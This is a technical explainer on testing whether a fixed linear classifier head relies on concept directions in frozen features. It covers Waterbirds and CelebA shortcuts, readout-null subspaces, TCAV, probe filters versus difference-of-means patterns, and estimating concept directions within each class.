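# Testing whether a fixed classifier head uses linear concept directions in frozen features

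## Readable, used and restorable: three different questions

An image classifier scores a picture for each of a fixed set of classes and chooses the class with the highest score. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which we can divide into an encoder and a head. The encoder is everything before the last layer, and it turns a picture x into a list of numbers z, called the feature vector. The head is the last layer. In the most common design, the head is linear and computes the scores as Wz + b, where W has one row of weights per class and b has one constant per class. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, z has 2,048 entries.

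After training, an investigator can freeze the encoder's weights so that a given picture always yields the same vector z. These vectors are the frozen features. A fixed head is one that is also left unchanged after training. With two classes, the sign of the margin, which is one class's score minus the other's, decides the answer.

Pictures of the same class differ in many ways unrelated to the class, such as the background or a date stamp in the corner. A concept is any such property. The presence of a concept often moves the features by roughly the same vector across pictures, and that vector is the concept direction. Whether a given concept does this has to be tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about such directions is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. In one of their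 examples, adding and subtracting directions in a set of word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies on an early test but under 30 percent on a larger one.

A concept is a shortcut if it is correlated with the class in the training data but doesn't define it. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can do very well until the correlation breaks.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with exactly this fault, called Waterbirds. They took bird photographs that came with an outline of each bird, cut the birds out and pasted them onto scenery from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl (albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) count as waterbirds, and every other species is a landbird. The water scenery is ocean or natural lake; the land scenery is bamboo or broadleaf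 forest. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds of each type appear against the matching scenery. Here the class is the type of bird and the concept is the background. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, give the sizes of the four resulting groups:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The validation and test sets split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives their sizes as 1,199 and 5,794 images. The usual metric is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies in the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an average test accuracy of 97.3 percent but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent.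 The average stays high because they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, where mismatched birds make up 5 percent.

The 60.0 figure doesn't hold for every ordinarily trained Waterbirds classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7 percent when Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after a single pass through the data, and 11.8 percent for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that Lu and Ji used as their reference. The result of testing a fixed head therefore applies to that particular head, not to Waterbirds classifiers in general.

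CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities, is a second case and involves no pasted images. The class is blond or dark hair, and the concept is gender. Sagawa and colleagues count only 1,387 images of blond men among the 162,770 used for training. A professional company labelled the attributes, some of which *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes as highly subjective.

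### What the three words mean

A concept is **readable** if a newly trained probe (a simple, usually linear classifier) can predict it from the frozen features. It is **used** if the concept's variation in the data changes the fixed head's output. It is **restorable** if strengthening its direction in the features reverses an earlier drop in its influence on the fixed head.

A toy version of the bird case shows how these questions differ. Each picture has two features. The first, bird, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second, background, is +1 for water scenery and −1 for land. The margin in favour of "waterbird" is 2 × bird + 3 × background, so a waterbird in a forest scores 2 − 3 = −1 and is classified as a landbird. The background is readable because the second feature encodes it exactly, and it is used because the margin depends on it.

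If we change the 3 to a 0, the background stays as readable as before, but the head now classifies all four groups correctly. Strengthening the second feature by any amount no longer changes the head's answers.

A different kind of repair leaves the weight back at 3 but trains the encoder further, which shrinks the second feature to ±0.4. The waterbird in the forest then scores 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. All four groups are again classified correctly, so worst-group accuracy is perfect. But if the second feature is tripled, the same bird scores 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, and the shortcut returns without any change to the head.

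Strictly speaking, the head still uses the shrunken background, which moves a waterbird's margin between 0.8 and 3.2 but never changes an answer. In any linear head, a direction that affects the margin when strengthened must already have affected it a little beforehand. Use and restorability therefore differ in degree, and a claim that a concept is restorable means little unless we know how much strengthening it took. Accuracy is a poor measure of use because it changes only when a margin changes sign.

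A head can also use a concept that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose that ocean scenery raises some feature, lakes lower it, and forests leave it in the middle. A head with weight on that feature gives the same bird a different margin in each setting. A linear probe for "water" has only one threshold on that feature, so it always puts oceans or lakes on the same side as forests. If the ocean and lake shifts cancel on average, restoration fails as well, at least when the concept direction is defined as the difference between the average water picture and the average land picture, because there is then no difference to strengthen.

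*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) argues that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. But Lu and Ji allow for a "probe miss", a concept that the probe fails to detect and that still affects the head. The first claim holds for an ideal probe, which would find any information present. But real probes have a fixed form and learn from limited examples (the training set has 56 waterbirds on land), so a poor probe score is only weak evidence that the head does not depend on the concept.

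Trained networks show the same gaps as the toy example. An experiment on the images themselves shows that ordinary Waterbirds classifiers use the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced the scenery with plain grey at test time, and the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on the original images rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. The scarcity of waterbirds on land cannot explain this improvement, because the network had been trained on no more of them than before.

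Readability is a poor guide to this kind of behaviour. Lu and Ji compared an ordinary network with seven that had been treated with various methods to weaken the shortcut. Within each type of bird, a linear probe predicted the background with 85.0 percent accuracy in the ordinary network and 84.6 percent on average in the treated ones. The treated networks' worst-group accuracy, however, ranged from 20.6 to 81.3 percent. One of the methods replaces only the head, so it could hardly have changed the probe's accuracy, but the other six could have made the background harder to read.

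*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares readable and used information more directly, in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It takes a probe that tells true statements from false ones and breaks it down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate components. Switching off components that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the output in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the same number of components that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. The ranking of components by importance to the probe overlapped with the ranking by importance to the model's behaviour by only about 12 percent, so by this measure most of what made the probe work mattered little to the model.

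### Why a new head answers a different question

Training a new head on the frozen features shows what can be read from z. It doesn't show whether the fixed head uses that information, because the fixed head's behaviour depends on its existing weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrated the difference while trying to repair classifiers. They kept the encoder and replaced the head with a new one, trained on a small set with four equally large groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. The original network got about a quarter of its worst group wrong even though its features supported much better predictions, and testing either head alone would not have shown this.

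Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then ran the comparison across training methods. Group DRO, which trains a network to minimise the loss of its worst group instead of the average loss, reached 90.6 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 68.8 for ordinary training. With refitted heads, the figures were 90.0 and 91.1. Refitting removed a gap of more than twenty points in the two networks' behaviour because the gap lay almost entirely in how the heads weighted the features, which is what a fixed-head test examines. An encoder trained only on ImageNet, a general image collection, still reached 88.2 percent with a new head.

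A striking example comes from machine unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove the influence of chosen examples, classes or concepts without retraining it from scratch. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch with one class left out, as the ideal against which to judge unlearning methods. These networks never gave the missing class as an answer. Yet a new linear head, trained on their frozen features with the class put back in, recognised it 77 percent of the time on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 and 85 percent on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. The networks could not have retained anything about the class, because they had never seen it. The features that separated the other classes also separated this one.

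A reassuring result for a fixed head may also no longer hold if the head changes. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) show in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* that two sets of features can differ in ways that don't affect the current head's output, but that these differences can generally affect predictions once the head adapts.

Retraining the head can also make a shortcut harder to restore. Lu and Ji took a network whose background shortcut was easy to restore, froze its features and retrained only the head, using both ordinary features and features with the background direction strengthened. Strengthening that direction had raised the share of mismatched birds classified by their background from 49.6 to 86.5 percent with the old head, but with the new head the share fell from 28.5 to 23.3 percent. This is unsurprising, since the new head was trained on features strengthened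 in the same way, but the encoder was identical in both runs, so restorability depends on the head as well as the features.

### Where the question came from

The probe dates from 2016, when Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of a network to test whether information about some factor was present there. They compared the probes to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained such a classifier to separate pictures of, say, striped things from random pictures. They took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as a "concept activation vector" and measured how the unchanged network's "zebra" score responds to a small step along it.

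In 2020 Elazar and colleagues took the next step by erasing linguistic properties from the language model BERT's features and measuring the effect on its word predictions. In some cases the predictions hardly changed, even though a probe had read the property well. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still gives this mismatch its own heading, "The Probe Causality Problem".

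The idea of restoring information grew out of doubts about unlearning. In February 2026, Jang, Lee and colleagues reported in *Suppression or Deletion* that most approximate unlearning methods suppress information but leave it recoverable in a network's intermediate layers. In July, Lu and Ji extended the idea from forgotten classes to shortcuts. Their test strengthens what remains of the concept direction and keeps the original head.

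For one concept and one fixed head, these tools can be used in the following order. The investigator first inspects the head's weights, which show which movements of z could change a margin. The investigator then estimates the concept direction separately within each class, so that the difference between a gull and a sparrow is not mistaken for the difference between sea and forest, and uses a probe to check that the concept is readable. Next, the investigator removes the direction, then adds it back or strengthens it, and measures the fixed head's output after each edit. Finally, as a control, the investigator repeats the edits along random directions, or along directions estimated from shuffled concept labels, to find out how much of the response any disturbance of the features would have produced.

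## What a fixed head can and cannot respond to

An investigator can work out from a linear head's weights how it will respond to any edit of the features, without running a single picture. Suppose the edit adds a vector d to a picture's features z. If w_a and w_b are the rows of W for classes a and b, the margin of a over b starts out as (w_a − w_b) · z plus a constant, where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The edit changes that margin by

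(w_a − w_b) · d

Neither the constant nor z appears in this expression, so a given edit moves the margin by the same amount for every picture. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) explains that under softmax, the margin, which is the difference between two scores, equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Adding 2 to the margin therefore multiplies the odds of a over b by e², about 7.4.

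### Visible and readout-null directions

Only differences between rows of W enter the formula. If a direction is perpendicular to all of these differences, moving features any distance along it changes no margin, and we call the direction readout-null. We call the span of the differences the visible subspace. Every edit is the sum of a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and only the part inside it affects the margins.

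The visible subspace is often much smaller than the feature space. With C classes there are C(C − 1)/2 pairs, but we can build every difference from the C − 1 differences that involve the last class, because w_a − w_b = (w_a − w_C) − (w_b − w_C). The subspace therefore has at most C − 1 dimensions. A two-class Waterbirds head on ResNet-50 features has one visible dimension and 2,047 readout-null dimensions, and a random direction has on average 1/2,048 of its squared length in the visible part. With many classes, the visible subspace can fill the whole feature space and leave no readout-null direction. This can happen with ViT-B/16, a common image transformer, which has 768 features and, when trained on ImageNet, 1,000 classes.

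Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, compute the visible subspace by subtracting the average row of W from every row, then finding an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length 1) for the span of the resulting rows. If these basis vectors are the columns of Q, the projector onto the visible subspace is P = QQᵀ. The visible part of an edit d is Pd, and the readout-null part is d − Pd. With two classes, Q has a single column, w_a − w_b divided by its length.

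Subtracting the average row matters because the rows may share a component. Moving the features along that component can raise every score by the same amount, which leaves every margin unchanged. Without the subtraction, the projector can keep one direction too many.

Computed weights are rarely exactly zero, so the investigator also has to decide when a direction counts as null. Q is usually found with the singular value decomposition, which gives each direction a singular value that measures how far a unit step along it moves the whole list of scores. Discarding every direction with a small singular value can be a serious mistake when there are many classes, because such a direction can still change the margin between two classes substantially. Suppose a head has 1,000 classes, and a unit step along one direction raises one score by 0.5, lowers another by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone.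 The singular value is only about 0.7, but the step moves the margin between those two classes by 1. A direction that raises half the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1 has a singular value of about 3.2, but moves no margin by more than 0.2.

Something similar happens in language models, whose last layer is a linear head with a class for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final features of ten such models within the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. Xu attributes this to the leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk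 into the", differing a good deal along directions where most of the vocabulary hardly differs. The results varied a lot across documents, and the changes in these directions affected the prediction more than the random ones in only 47 to 68 percent of them, depending on the model. Still, it is safer to check a nearly null direction against the margins of interest than to drop it because its singular value is small.

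### Sensitivity times variation

The formula gives the head's response to an edit that somebody chooses to make. Whether the head uses a concept also depends on how much the features vary with that concept in real pictures. Let v be a concept direction of length 1, and let g be the gap along it, meaning the average distance between the features of pictures with and without the concept. The head's sensitivity to the direction is (w_a − w_b) · v, and the concept moves the margin on average by

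sensitivity × gap = (w_a − w_b) · v × g

If either the sensitivity or the gap is zero, the concept has no average effect along that direction. Sensitivity is also a poor basis for comparing networks because it depends on the scale of the features. For example, dividing one feature by ten and multiplying its weights by ten does not change the classifier's outputs. The sensitivity to that feature becomes ten times as large and the gap becomes a tenth as large, so their product stays the same.

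A head with three features and margin weights (2, 1, 0) is enough to show the main cases. Suppose each feature also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.05, for reasons unrelated to the concept.

A concept with a gap of 2 along (0, 0, 1) is easy to read, since the two groups of pictures lie 40 standard deviations apart, but it doesn't move the margin because the third weight is 0. A concept with the same gap along (0, 1, 0) is just as easy to read and moves the margin by 2.

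Now suppose further training shrinks this second gap to 0.2. If a probe's threshold is at the midpoint, it is 0.1, or two standard deviations, from each group's average, so with normally distributed noise the probe misclassifies about 2.3 percent of pictures. The margin moves by only 0.2, so training has removed nine tenths of the concept's effect on the head, while the probe's accuracy has fallen from nearly 100 percent to 97.7 percent. Adding 1.8 to the second feature of every picture that has the concept widens the gap to 2 again and restores the full effect.

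| Gap between pictures with and without the concept | Readable | Used | Restorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 along (0, 0, 1) | Yes | No: the margin never moves | No: strengthening has no effect |
| 2 along (0, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes: the margin moves by 2 | Not applicable: nothing has weakened it |
| 0.2 along (0, 1, 0) | Yes, with 2.3% errors | Slightly: the margin moves by 0.2 | Yes: adding 1.8 brings back the full 2 |
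| 0 along (0, 1, 0) | No | No | No: there is no gap to strengthen |

As the last row shows, adding 2 along (0, 1, 0) moves the margin by 2 even if no picture's features ever varied in that direction with the concept. A response to an added vector therefore shows that the head is sensitive to the direction, but only measuring the features can show whether they vary along it with the concept.

Looking at the weights one by one can also mislead. A concept that raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 2 changes two features with nonzero weights, but the margin does not change, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The direction (1, −2, 0) is therefore as readout-null as (0, 0, 1). The direction (0, 1, 0) is only partly visible, because this head's only visible direction is (2, 1, 0). The gap (0, 2, 0) splits into a visible part, (0.8, 0.4, 0), and a readout-null part, (−0.8, 1.6, 0). The visible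 part has a fifth of the gap's squared length and produces the entire margin change of 2.

With more than two classes, a concept may affect the choice between one pair of classes but not another. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) therefore ranks concepts for a specific pair, such as beagle and English foxhound. It tests the rankings for 202 pairs by deleting concept directions from the features and measuring the change in each pair's margin.

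### When the head is not linear

Some heads contain a hidden layer or rescale the features before applying the weights. The response to d then depends on z, and no single set of margin weights describes the head. What an investigator can still compute is a slope. If m(z) is the margin, its directional derivative at z along v is

∇m(z) · v

where ∇m(z) lists how fast the margin rises with each feature at that point. In a linear head it equals (w_a − w_b) · v everywhere.

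TCAV, which Kim and colleagues built on concept activation vectors, uses this kind of slope, but for the score of one class instead of a margin. The TCAV score is the fraction of that class's pictures for which the slope is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields some vector, so they typically repeat the training 500 times against different random pictures and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as signs of mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence.

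For a linear head, the TCAV score carries very little information. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the slope is the same for every picture, so the score is 1 if w_k · v is positive and 0 otherwise, where w_k is the row for the class in question. In the three-feature example, if (0, 1, 0) raises a class's score, TCAV gives it a 1 whether the gap is 2 or 0.2. A readout-null direction can also get a 1. The margin weights (2, 1, 0) could be the difference between the rows (2, 1, 5) and (0, 0, 5). Moving along (0, 0, 1) would then raise both classes' scores equally, so its TCAV score would be 1 for each class even though the choice between them would not change. For a linear head, the signed size of (w_a − w_b) · v × g takes less computation and is more informative.

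The scores can also shift substantially after small changes to the pictures used as examples of the concept, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026). Aslam and colleagues trace much of this variation to the type of linear classifier that supplies the direction, and they reduced the variation considerably by replacing the usual classifier.

A slope describes only very small edits. Suppose the margin is 2z₁ + max(0, z₂ − 1), where the second feature has no effect until it passes 1. At z₂ = 0.1 the slope along that feature is zero, but adding 1.8 takes the feature to 1.9 and raises the margin by 0.9. A slope can also overstate the effect of an edit if it is steep at the starting point and flattens soon after. The true change is the average slope along the whole path from z to z + d, multiplied by the length of the path, so the investigator should compute m(z + d) − m(z) directly and try edits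 of several sizes.

Even a linear head responds nonlinearly to edits if the investigator records probabilities. With two classes, raising the margin from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising the margin from 6 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.998 to just under 1. The same edit adds 2 to the margin in both cases, which is a good reason to report margins.

If the head normalises the features, changing a feature with zero weight can still change the margin. Suppose the weights are again (2, 1, 0), but the head first divides the features by their length. A picture with features (1, 0, 0) has a margin of 2. Adding 2 along (0, 0, 1) increases the length to √5 and reduces the margin to 2/√5, or about 0.9, even though the margin's slope in that direction is zero at the starting point. This edit can flip the answer only if the head has a constant term, because otherwise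 the division shrinks all margins by the same factor and leaves their signs unchanged.

Trained language models contain a mechanism of this kind. Many apply LayerNorm just before the last layer, subtracting the mean of the features and dividing by their standard deviation. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons whose large output weights point almost entirely along directions the last layer nearly ignores. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 features, the last layer's singular values drop to almost zero at around the 755th.

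They then fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with LayerNorm's divisor allowed to change and once with it held constant. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six of the suspect neurons, and in some cases the effect with a constant divisor was only a small fraction of the total. These neurons mostly change the model's confidence and seldom its top choice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the mechanism is absent from versions of the models that have no LayerNorm. It makes sense to measure every edit to a normalised head's input both ways, since the weights alone account for the direct effect but not for the effect through the divisor.

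### Information that a head ignores

Information that a head ignores may still be useful. Systems that accept a classifier's answer only when it is confident commonly measure confidence by the highest softmax probability. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that a single number like this has only one gradient direction at any given point. On ViT-B/16, small movements in the 767 dimensions orthogonal to that direction leave the confidence unchanged to first order. This happens even if the head has no readout-null direction, because the information is lost when the 1,000 scores are reduced to one number. The ignored directions also differ from image to image, so they don't form a fixed subspace that one could project out.

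To recover some of the information that confidence doesn't capture, Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions along which the training features vary most. In the remaining directions, they measured how far a picture lay from training pictures of its predicted class, then combined this distance with the confidence. The combination ranked correct answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests, across five networks and 77 kinds of altered or unusual pictures. The improvements were small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ViT-B/16 went from 0.8537 to 0.8545, and EfficientNet-B4, where confidence had worked worst, went from 0.8318 to 0.8406. This doesn't show that the extra information lies in a readout-null subspace, because Shin and Kim chose the directions to remove by variance, not by the head's weights.

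*Task Adaptation Through Guidance in Frozen Feature Upsampling* (Wang, 2026) uses a stricter construction for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. A frozen encoder produces features for a coarse grid of image patches, a frozen upsampler blends them into a fine grid, and a frozen linear head classifies the result. Wang trained a small module that adds a correction to the coarse features, but first multiplied each correction by I − QQᵀ, where Q here spans the head's weights without subtracting their average. The correction therefore could not change any of the head's scores on the coarse features, which is a slightly stronger condition than keeping every margin fixed.

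The segmentation still improved. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, rose by 1.4 points on the VOC image set and by 2.0 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The upsampler blends the features and also uses them to decide how much weight each patch gets. When Wang used the corrected features only to set the weights, the VOC score stayed at 85.7 percent, but it fell back to the original 84.3 when they were used only for blending. A direction is therefore readout-null only for a particular head, and changing it can still affect the output if another component also receives the features.

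A readout-null direction can stop being readout-null when the head changes. A training step on one example changes each row of a linear head's W by a multiple of that example's feature vector. If the features have any component along a readout-null direction, the head can gain weight on it. For example, starting from margin weights (2, 1, 0), a step of 0.1 on a picture with features (1, 0, 1) gives (2.1, 1, 0.1). A concept with a gap of 2 along (0, 0, 1), which had no effect before, now moves the margin by 0.2.

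Dolgova and colleagues prove a theorem about two sets of features that produce identical outputs under the same head. After one training step on a given example, the outputs stay identical only if, for every picture, the difference between its two feature vectors is perpendicular to that example's features. For the outputs to stay identical after a step on any one of a sufficiently varied collection of examples, the difference must be zero. The requirement is weaker for two complete models, each with its own head. They still agree after every such step if the inner product of the feature vectors for each pair of pictures is the same in both models, so one model's features may be a rotated copy of the other's.

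Their experiments suggest that networks with similar outputs can have features that differ considerably. They took small image transformers from which eight unlearning methods had removed a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training data, froze the features and trained new heads to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. A network retrained from scratch without the removed data reached 90.3 percent accuracy. The unlearned networks, most of which had done well on the standard unlearning measures, ranged from 75.5 to 89.7 percent. The experiment goes well beyond the conditions of the theorem, because the unlearned networks matched the retrained one only approximately even before they were given new heads, and a completely new head is a much bigger change than a single step.

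## Estimating the concept direction within each class

The simplest way to estimate a concept direction is to take the pictures of one class, split them by whether they have the concept, and subtract one group's average features from the other's. For class c,

v_c = (average z in class c with the concept) − (average z in class c without it)

The vector's length is the gap, and its dot product with a linear head's margin weights is the concept's average effect on the margin in that class. A pooled direction is the same subtraction over all classes at once:

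v_pooled = (average z with the concept) − (average z without it)

Pooling the classes does little harm if the concept is equally common in every class. But a shortcut is more common in one class than in another, so the pictures with it and the pictures without it also differ in their mix of classes, and the pooled direction includes that difference.

Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and a concept occurs in 90 percent of A's pictures and 10 percent of B's. The concept shifts the features by (0, 1, 0) in both classes. Among pictures with the same concept value, A's average features exceed B's by (4, 0, 0). Class A makes up 90 percent of the pictures with the concept and 10 percent of those without it, so the pooled direction is (0, 1, 0) + (0.9 − 0.1) × (4, 0, 0) = (3.2, 1, 0), while the direction within each class is (0, 1, 0).

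A head with margin weights (2, 0, 0) does not use the concept. Moving a picture along the class-conditional direction correctly leaves its margin unchanged, but moving it along the pooled direction changes the margin by 6.4. An investigator who used the pooled direction would wrongly conclude that the head relies heavily on the concept, and collecting more pictures with the same imbalance would not correct the mistake.

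If the concept's shift is the same in both classes, the general rule is

v_pooled = v_c + (A's share with the concept − A's share without it) × (class difference)

In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 85.2 percent of the pictures with water backgrounds and 1.6 percent of those with land backgrounds. A background direction estimated from both classes together would therefore contain about 84 percent of the difference between a waterbird and a landbird.

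Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) built *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark that compares 16 ways of finding concept directions in the features of three frozen image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. When they sampled Waterbirds pictures at random, the directions reflected the birds instead of the scenery, so they estimated the land direction from landbirds only and the water direction from waterbirds only.

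Another remedy is to subtract each class's average from its features and then pool the results. In the example, this gives the right direction but the wrong length. Class A's average includes 0.9 of the concept's shift, so A's pictures with the concept end up at 0.1 of the shift and those without it at −0.9. The figures for B are 0.9 and −0.1. Weighted by the number of pictures from each class, the pooled average is 0.18 with the concept and −0.18 without it, so the gap is 0.36 of the shift instead of 1. Averaging the two class-conditional directions avoids this shrinkage.

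### The weights of a probe point elsewhere

Many studies use the weight vector of a probe as the concept direction. This vector can be used to detect the concept, but it generally doesn't point in the direction in which the features move when the concept appears. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this difference in 2014 for classifiers of brain recordings, and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues applied the distinction to concept directions in image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space* (2025). They call the weight vector a filter and the direction of movement a pattern.

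If t is the concept label, the pattern is Cov(z, t)/Var(t), which for a yes-or-no label has the same direction as the difference of means. The filter of a least-squares probe is proportional to

Σ⁻¹ × pattern

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. Using the covariance of the noise within each concept group gives the same filter up to its length.

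Suppose a class has two features. The concept raises the first by 1 and doesn't change the second, so the pattern is (1, 0). Both features also vary for other reasons, each with a variance of 1, and this noise has a correlation of 0.8 between them. The filter is then (2.78, −2.22). The second feature gets a large negative weight because subtracting it removes some of the noise it shares with the first. With normally distributed noise and a threshold halfway between the groups, a probe that uses only the first feature classifies 69 percent of pictures correctly, and one that uses the filter classifies 80 percent.

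But the filter is a bad guide to what a head uses. A head with margin weights (0, 1) uses only the second feature, so the concept has no effect on it, yet moving features along the filter changes its margin by −2.22. A test along the filter can also miss a real effect. The concept changes the margin of a head with weights (0.8, 1) by 0.8, but moving features along the filter changes it by 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0.

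Estimating a filter direction within a class does not stop noise from distorting it. Pahde and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional case in which the concept occurs only in some pictures of one class, and the classifier's weights are perpendicular to the concept's true direction. They fitted a pattern and a filter within that class while rotating the noise direction. The sensitivity along the pattern stayed correctly at zero, while the sensitivity along the filter rose and fell with the angle of the noise.

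They then tested trained networks on pictures they could produce with and without the concept. They stamped a date on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed the wings, beaks and other parts of computer-generated birds. They used the difference between the feature vectors of a picture's two versions as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear support vector machine (SVM), a common kind of probe, were. The SVM was better at telling pictures with the concept from those without it.

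Pahde and colleagues also repaired classifiers by penalising sensitivity along the estimated direction, and better alignment helped in some cases but not all. On test pictures that all had the date stamped on them, the pattern raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 54 to 73 percent, while filters raised it to at most 60 percent. However, the pattern also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84 to 76 percent. On the X-rays, the best filter reached 74 percent and the pattern 67 percent.

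*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filter and the difference of means are two points on a single scale. The paper scores each direction by how well position along it predicts the concept (the squared correlation), multiplied by the features' variance along it raised to a power γ. With γ = 0, the score depends only on the squared correlation, and the best direction is the filter. With γ = 1, the best direction is the difference of means. As γ grows, the best direction approaches the one in which the features vary most, whatever causes that variation.

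Fel and colleagues then trained heads on frozen features of Waterbirds pictures while penalising their dependence on each of these directions. With the filter, worst-group accuracy was only about 61 percent for a linear head and 63 percent for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ and levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2. In that range, the nonlinear head did about 1.5 points better than with the difference of means. The difference of means is therefore close to the best direction, and it needs no tuning.

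### What else comes with the concept

The direction can include more than the concept, even when we use the pattern and estimate it within a class. For example, if pictures of cars usually also contain roads, the "car" direction will include road features.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much probes depend on things that tend to appear alongside an object. For each of 148 kinds of objects, they trained a probe on the ResNet-50 features of 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They then ran the probe on more pictures without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other pictures without the object, so it never saw a picture of the object. On new pictures, half of them with the object, the second probe still averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent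 for the first. The two probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 perpendicular). For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to occur in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

The experiment shows that a probe can be quite accurate without being trained on any examples of its concept. It does not show how much of the first probe's accuracy comes from surrounding objects, although Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute a significant portion to them. The false positives were selected because they lay far along the first probe's direction, and this selection alone makes the second probe's direction more similar to the first's. Even a probe aligned exactly with the true concept direction would have some false positives because of noise, and a second probe trained on them could recover much the same direction.

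What the directions respond to is better evidence. The ordinary probe for cars responded to vegetation and road, and the one for buildings often responded to an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky is common there. Differences of means gave visualisations typically indistinguishable from those of the probes, so replacing the filter with the pattern would not have solved this problem.

Estimating the concept direction within each class removes only the concept's confounding with the class. In Waterbirds this is nearly enough, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. CelebA consists of real photographs, so a gender direction estimated only from blond people still reflects beards, make-up and anything else that differs between blond men and blond women. If those attributes have labels, the investigator can also hold them fixed, for example by comparing beardless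 men with beardless women. But each added condition leaves fewer pictures, and the training set has only 1,387 blond men.

CelebA also shows that differences of means for different attributes can point in similar directions. Zaigrajew and colleagues used gender as the class and estimated directions for the other 39 attributes. With DINOv2 features, the cosine between a difference-of-means direction and the most similar direction for another attribute averaged 0.82, compared with 0.17 for the SVM. On pictures without the attribute, removing its difference-of-means direction lowered gender classification accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, compared with 0.02 points for removing the SVM direction.

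This result supports filters less strongly than it appears to, because the estimation pooled men and women. Of the people labelled as having a moustache, 99.96 percent are also labelled male, so a pooled moustache direction is largely a gender direction, and removing it harms a gender classifier. Much of the overlap is therefore probably due to the class confound again. A filter is less affected because it gives little weight to directions in which the features vary a lot for other reasons, and gender is likely to be one of these directions in CelebA.

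### Paired pictures

The cleanest comparison uses two versions of the same picture, one with the concept and one without it. Both sides of the subtraction then contain the same birds, poses and cameras, so neither the class nor any other property of the original picture can bias the result. Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction this way from 128 pictures showing 64 birds on both land and water, without using class labels. Their training set could not provide within-class estimates because every bird in it appeared against its matching background. Each class therefore had no pictures for one of the two averages, which leaves v_c undefined.

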